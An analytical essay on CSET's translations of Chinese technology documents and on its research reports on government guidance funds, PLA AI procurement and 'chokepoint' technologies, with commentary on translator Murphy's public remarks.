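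The study does not cover CSET, and its findings on selection apply only partly to it. CSET works on security and emerging technology, so readers wouldn't expect its catalogue to represent China as a whole. Some documents are also obvious choices for any archive. For example, CSIS's *At the 20th collective study session of the CCP Politburo* is a separate translation of the same report on AI that Murphy translated. Murphy's headline omits the word "healthy" from "healthy and orderly development", though his text includes it, and the omission seems unlikely to change anyone's view of Chinese policy.

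The argument about framing applies more directly to the Snapshot on generative AI, where CSET goes beyond summary. It tells readers that the standards reflect the leadership's worries about objectionable content and that it is unclear how far companies will comply. It describes the May 2024 draft as mainly aimed at "content the Communist Party finds objectionable", but its examples include defamation and copyright infringement, which are illegal in most countries. CSET's summary of the February 2024 document, which has almost the same list of risks, is fairer because it separates internationally recognised risks from those specific to Chinese censorship.

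The standards partly support CSET's emphasis. They require companies to have at least 200 filter keywords for each risk under "socialist core values" and at least 100 for each kind of discrimination, but set no number for the other risks. But the Snapshot leaves out the clause on deception, self-replication and weapons, which may be what an AI safety researcher would most want to know about. A reader could conclude that the Chinese drafters had considered little beyond censorship, privacy and supply chains.

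CSET's introduction to the draft AI ethics measures describes reviews to confirm that AI does not endanger lives or "undermine the Communist Party-led social order". The draft's definition of its scope refers to "public order", alongside health, dignity, the environment and sustainable development. Digital Watch's *China AI ethics draft translated by Georgetown's CSET* summarises the same translation in the draft's terms and does not mention the Party. CSET's wording is an interpretation of "public order", though it may well be right about what the term means in China.

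An earlier CSET Snapshot on Chinese white papers about the AI industry (CSET, 2023), by contrast, mostly describes what each of its seven documents covers and who wrote it. Neither Snapshot names an author for its judgements, and Murphy's role as contact for feedback does not show that he wrote them.

CSET links to its translations and their sources, so even someone who reads no Chinese can check CSET's framing by comparing its summary with the translated text. The links are less useful for judging CSET's selection, since they lead only to documents it has already chosen. Outsiders can suggest others through a public request form, but CSET decides which to translate.

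## Research reports and public comments on China's technology policy

CSET also uses Chinese documents as evidence in its own research. Murphy's staff page lists five examples from 2021 and 2022: a collection of Chinese government budgets, two papers on state-backed investment funds, a report on the Chinese military's purchases of AI, and a study of technologies that China has to import. Murphy is a named author of at least three. It is unclear how he and his co-authors divided the work, but all of it depends on reading and translating Chinese. Most of the evidence dates from 2014 to 2020, so the findings are now historical.

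CSET's *Chinese State Council Budget Tracker* is the simplest of the five. China's ministries must publish yearly reports on their structure and planned spending. CSET collected the 2019 reports of 30 departments and offices and translated more than a dozen. Murphy is the third of its four authors. Fedasiuk, Weinstein and colleagues warn that the tracker covers only the central government. That leaves out much of China's technology spending, because provinces and cities run most of the investment funds that Murphy and two colleagues studied next.

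### Guidance funds

A guidance fund (政府引导基金) is a public-private fund that is supposed to make a profit and build up industries the state favours. A government agency sets a fundraising target, contributes part of the money and looks for investors to supply the rest, usually 70% to 80%. A manager then invests in companies or in other funds.

In *Understanding Chinese Government Guidance Funds* (2021), Luong, Arnold and Murphy examined how well the funds worked, using only Chinese-language sources. They read hundreds of policies, audit reports, news stories, interviews, blogs and other documents, mostly from November 2014 to November 2020. By early 2020, China had 1,741 of these funds, which had raised 4.76 trillion RMB ($672 billion), or 43% of their 11 trillion RMB ($1.55 trillion) target.

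The funds also had trouble spending what they raised. In 2018, China's National Audit Office checked a sample of provincial venture capital funds and found that one in six had never made an outside investment. Many funds were meant to back young companies, but only about a quarter of investments went to companies at the seed or start-up stage, according to a state financial news outlet. The authors blame cautious officials, inexperienced managers and rules that required funds to invest locally, even in places with few suitable companies.

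One of the report's main findings depends on how to translate 社会资本, literally "social capital". The term refers to money from investors other than the government that sponsors the fund. Many commentators take it to mean private money, but much of it comes from state-owned companies and banks. In four Shandong funds, the government and provincial state-owned companies supplied about 80% of the capital. The report keeps the literal translation and explains it. "Private capital" would have read more naturally but hidden how much of the money comes from the state.

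Another translation is less clear. The report quotes a 2016 audit of 235 funds, which found that "only 15% of funds in place actually raised social capital". "Funds in place" could mean investment funds or money received, so the quote could mean that 15% of the funds had outside investors or that 15% of the money came from them.

Luong and her co-authors conclude that many guidance funds were badly designed and run, but that the model was still very likely better than direct subsidies or state ownership. The evidence of bad design and management is stronger because it includes government audits. Much of the case for the funds' benefits comes from people who ran or promoted them. One finance official from the city of Weifang supplies four of the quotations in the main text. Luong and her co-authors sort their sources by how closely they reflect official views, and warn that an authoritative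 source may still be inaccurate. An appendix gives longer translated excerpts, so readers can judge the quotations in context. The report also lists 19 signs of improvement to watch for, each paired with a sign of failure.

The report gives Murphy's title as "Chinese STEM translation lead", which is narrower than his title in CSET's translation credits. CSET's shorter companion paper, *Chinese Government Guidance Funds*, summarizes the main findings and refers readers to the full report for sources. *Promise and Pitfalls of Government Guidance Funds in China*, a later study in *The China Quarterly*, uses a database of individual investments and cites the CSET report as an exception in the earlier literature.

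### AI contracts of the Chinese military

In *Harnessed Lightning* (2021), Fedasiuk, Melot and Murphy used purchasing records to find out what kinds of AI the People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's armed forces, was buying. They began with 66,207 notices that military units and state-owned defence companies published between 30 March and 1 December 2020. Of these, 21,086 announced equipment contracts, and 18,354 of the contracts were public. They searched the contract names for 14 keywords, such as "algorithm", "unmanned" and "intelligent", and found 523 matches. They removed 180 that had little to do with AI, which left 343, or 1.9% of the public contracts.

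Some of the keywords were ambiguous. 学习, "learning", is part of the Chinese term for machine learning, but searches for it also returned contracts for military education. 智能, "intelligent", was harder to judge because the notices give little detail about how a product works. The authors chose a broad definition of AI and kept most of the "intelligent" equipment, so the 343 contracts probably include some ordinary automation. They sorted the contracts into seven uses by hand and checked the result with an AI research assistant.

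Intelligent or autonomous vehicles, mostly aircraft, accounted for 121 of the contracts. Another 63 were for intelligence and surveillance, 38 for maintenance and logistics, and 29 for information and electronic warfare. One military unit ordered a multilingual text-processing system from a company in Nanjing. The company advertised speech software that could translate foreign languages into Chinese with 80% accuracy, and its products ran on chips from the American company Nvidia.

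The report lists 273 suppliers, most of them private companies founded after 2010. American export controls and sanctions named only 8% of them. This may be the report's most useful finding for policymakers because it is based on a list of companies rather than an estimate of spending.

The paper's estimate that China's military spends more than $1.6 billion a year on AI is weaker. It starts from China's official 2021 defence budget of $209 billion and assumes that 41% went on equipment, as in 2017, which gives about $86 billion. It then takes 1.9% of that, treating AI's share of the number of contracts as if it were its share of the money. Only 205 of the AI contracts listed a price, averaging $240,000 each and totalling about $49 million.

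Fedasiuk and colleagues describe the $1.6 billion as a minimum because the data exclude secret projects and most research. But they also note that the AI contracts were small, so if other equipment contracts were larger on average, AI's share of public purchases would be below 1.9%. Their conclusion that China spent about as much on military AI as the United States is therefore only a rough comparison, and they acknowledge that the two countries define AI and count spending differently.

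Murphy appears in this report as "the translation manager", so his title had changed by October 2021, two months before the new one first appears in the translation credits. More recently, Sam Bresnick of CSET wrote in *China Bets Big on Military AI* that dependence on foreign chips, a possible shortage of skilled staff and centralised decision-making limit the PLA's use of AI.

### "Chokepoints"

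Chinese leaders often complain that foreigners control important technologies, but they rarely say which ones. In 2018, *Science and Technology Daily*, the newspaper of China's science ministry, published 35 articles, each describing a technology that China had to import and what might happen if the supply stopped. CSET published *Chokepoints*, its study of the series, in May 2022. Murphy is the only contact named in CSET's *Summary of Chokepoints*, which suggests that he led the work.

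The study's appendix, *Key Details of the 35 "Chokepoint" Technologies*, is a spreadsheet that summarises each article in its own row. It separates what named experts told the newspaper from the reporters' own statements, puts CSET's comments in brackets and links to archived copies of the Chinese pages. The examples below describe the situation in 2018.

| Technology | Leading foreign suppliers | China's difficulty | China's progress |
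|---|---|---|---|
| Photolithography machines for making chips | ASML (Netherlands), Nikon and Canon (Japan) | Blueprints would not be enough without decades of practical knowledge | A Shanghai company was gaining patents and training staff |
| Vacuum evaporators for high-end screens | Canon Tokki (Japan) | About a dozen high-end machines a year at most, at over $100 million each | Trial versions of production equipment |
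| Touch sensors for industrial robots | Japanese companies, ATI (US) | Some Chinese sensors cost more than American ones, and quality varied | Close to the world's best on one measure of error |
| Heavy-duty gas turbines | GE (US), Mitsubishi (Japan), Siemens (Germany), Ansaldo (Italy) | Suppliers refused to share core technology | Self-sufficient in turbines under 50 megawatts |
| Database software | Oracle, IBM, Microsoft and Teradata (US) | Banks and telephone companies would not consider Chinese products | Start-ups were likely to choose Chinese cloud services |

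Many of the causes lay within China. Chinese companies often bought foreign parts because they did not trust domestic ones, and university inventions often failed to reach the market. China mined the best indium and tin for a touchscreen coating and exported them to Japan, but Chinese screen makers still imported the finished material because that was easier. According to the article on chip design software, a short American ban would be especially worrying because Chinese engineers would use pirated copies and wait for it to end, whereas a ban of several decades would force China to develop its own software.

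Some of CSET's bracketed comments add information that the newspaper left out. One article mentions "a certain gene sequencing enterprise in China", which CSET says is almost certainly the company BGI. The article on steel for rocket engines is the only one that names no foreign supplier or country, and CSET suggests that the newspaper may not have wanted to reveal whom China was copying.

The appendix's row on LiDAR, the laser sensors used in self-driving cars, also mistakenly repeats a passage about touch sensors for robots instead of describing China's difficulties with LiDAR. Readers have to go to the archived Chinese article to find out what those difficulties were.

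The series is good evidence of what Chinese specialists worried about in 2018, but it does not measure how dependent China was. Several of the experts worked for Chinese manufacturers or research institutes that stood to gain from more state support. The articles were four years old when CSET published its study, and The Wire China's *What China Needs* called them "slightly dated" while praising their candour.

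More recent work shows uneven progress. Fedasiuk and Torres (2026) report in *The Lithography Loophole* that Chinese firms are starting to make near-frontier chips with older lithography machines. Caixin Global's *China's US Import Dependence Is Narrowing Unevenly* (2026) lists 158 categories of goods in which China still gets more than 30% of its imports from the United States.

### Public comments

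Murphy's public comments on Chinese technology policy are brief and do not set out a developed position. He does not appear to have given interviews or made public statements on AI safety or alignment. The documents he edits do not indicate his own views on these subjects. CSET held an event on *Harnessed Lightning* titled "Deconstructing China's Vision for the Future of Warfare," but it is unclear whether he spoke at it.

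In August 2025, Murphy wrote that China's recent plans for particular sectors contain very little about acquiring foreign technology and that the country is "not playing catch-up so much anymore". That month, CSET published a Translation Snapshot that covers the 14th Five-Year Plan and six more detailed plans that followed it, on big data, technical standards, transport, the market for technology, education and agriculture.

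CSET's summaries of these plans mostly support the first part of his comment. The two 2025 plans, on education and agriculture, call for China to become more self-sufficient in technology. The exception is the September 2022 plan on the market for technology, which aims to turn more research into commercial products. Most of it concerns domestic innovation, but it also proposes new ways to exploit foreign technology, including technology transfer and recruiting skilled people.

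The plans are weaker evidence that China has stopped trying to catch up. Its government might write less about foreign technology because it needs less of it, or because writing about it attracts attention abroad. Calls for self-sufficiency also suggest that China still has imports to replace. Some of the methods *Chokepoints* describes for replacing them, such as reverse engineering and buying foreign companies, are themselves ways to acquire foreign technology.

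How far China still has to catch up also depends on the field. In 2018, one expert already thought that Chinese companies could start level with foreign ones in a new type of LiDAR. In chipmaking, however, Fedasiuk and Torres still thought in 2026 that the United States and its allies could restrict China's purchases of older lithography machines. Murphy's "so much" allows for such differences, and his comment seems reasonable as a description of a trend.

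The Snapshot mistakenly prints the Chinese title of the agriculture plan above its summary of the education plan, so a search for that title would lead to the wrong document. The English titles of both plans translate 强国 as "powerhouse", which is harder to confuse with "great power" than "power", the translation CSET uses elsewhere.

Murphy's other comment, from January 2025, was about Song-Chun Zhu, head of the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence. Murphy said that Zhu "sounds like a prophet" for rejecting reliance on big data, computing power and large models. Zhu had spoken at a Peking University forum on 11 January. A state-run news outlet published an account the next day, Economic View's *The Race to General Purpose Artificial Intelligence* (2025). CSET's usual outside firm translated it into English, and Murphy edited the translation, which is dated 29 January.

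Zhu argued that the race to build general-purpose AI is also a struggle over whose account of it people believe. In CSET's translation, he describes how belief in an American lead can widen that lead. People and companies in other countries lose confidence, invest more cautiously and innovate more slowly. International investors put money into the United States, where it funds more research. Zhu calls the result a "confidence gap".

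The timing may explain the word "prophet". On 20 January, the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model that rivalled leading American ones. Hannas, Chang and Chou (2025) write in *Wuhan's AI Development* that DeepSeek succeeded in a field where people had believed the American lead was uncontested. That supports Zhu's argument about confidence, but it is much weaker support for his doubts about large models, because DeepSeek's model was itself a large one.

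Other Chinese scientists had doubts similar to Zhu's, which Hannas, Chang and colleagues described in *Chinese Critiques of Large Language Models* (2025), a CSET report published the same month. Hannas and colleagues reported that by May, China's leading state-funded AI institutes were exploring other routes to general AI, though large models still took a significant part of the country's AI investment. Chinese companies are also still pursuing computing power. In April 2026, Fedasiuk and Torres expected China to be able to produce millions of advanced chips that year for Huawei to build into AI processors.
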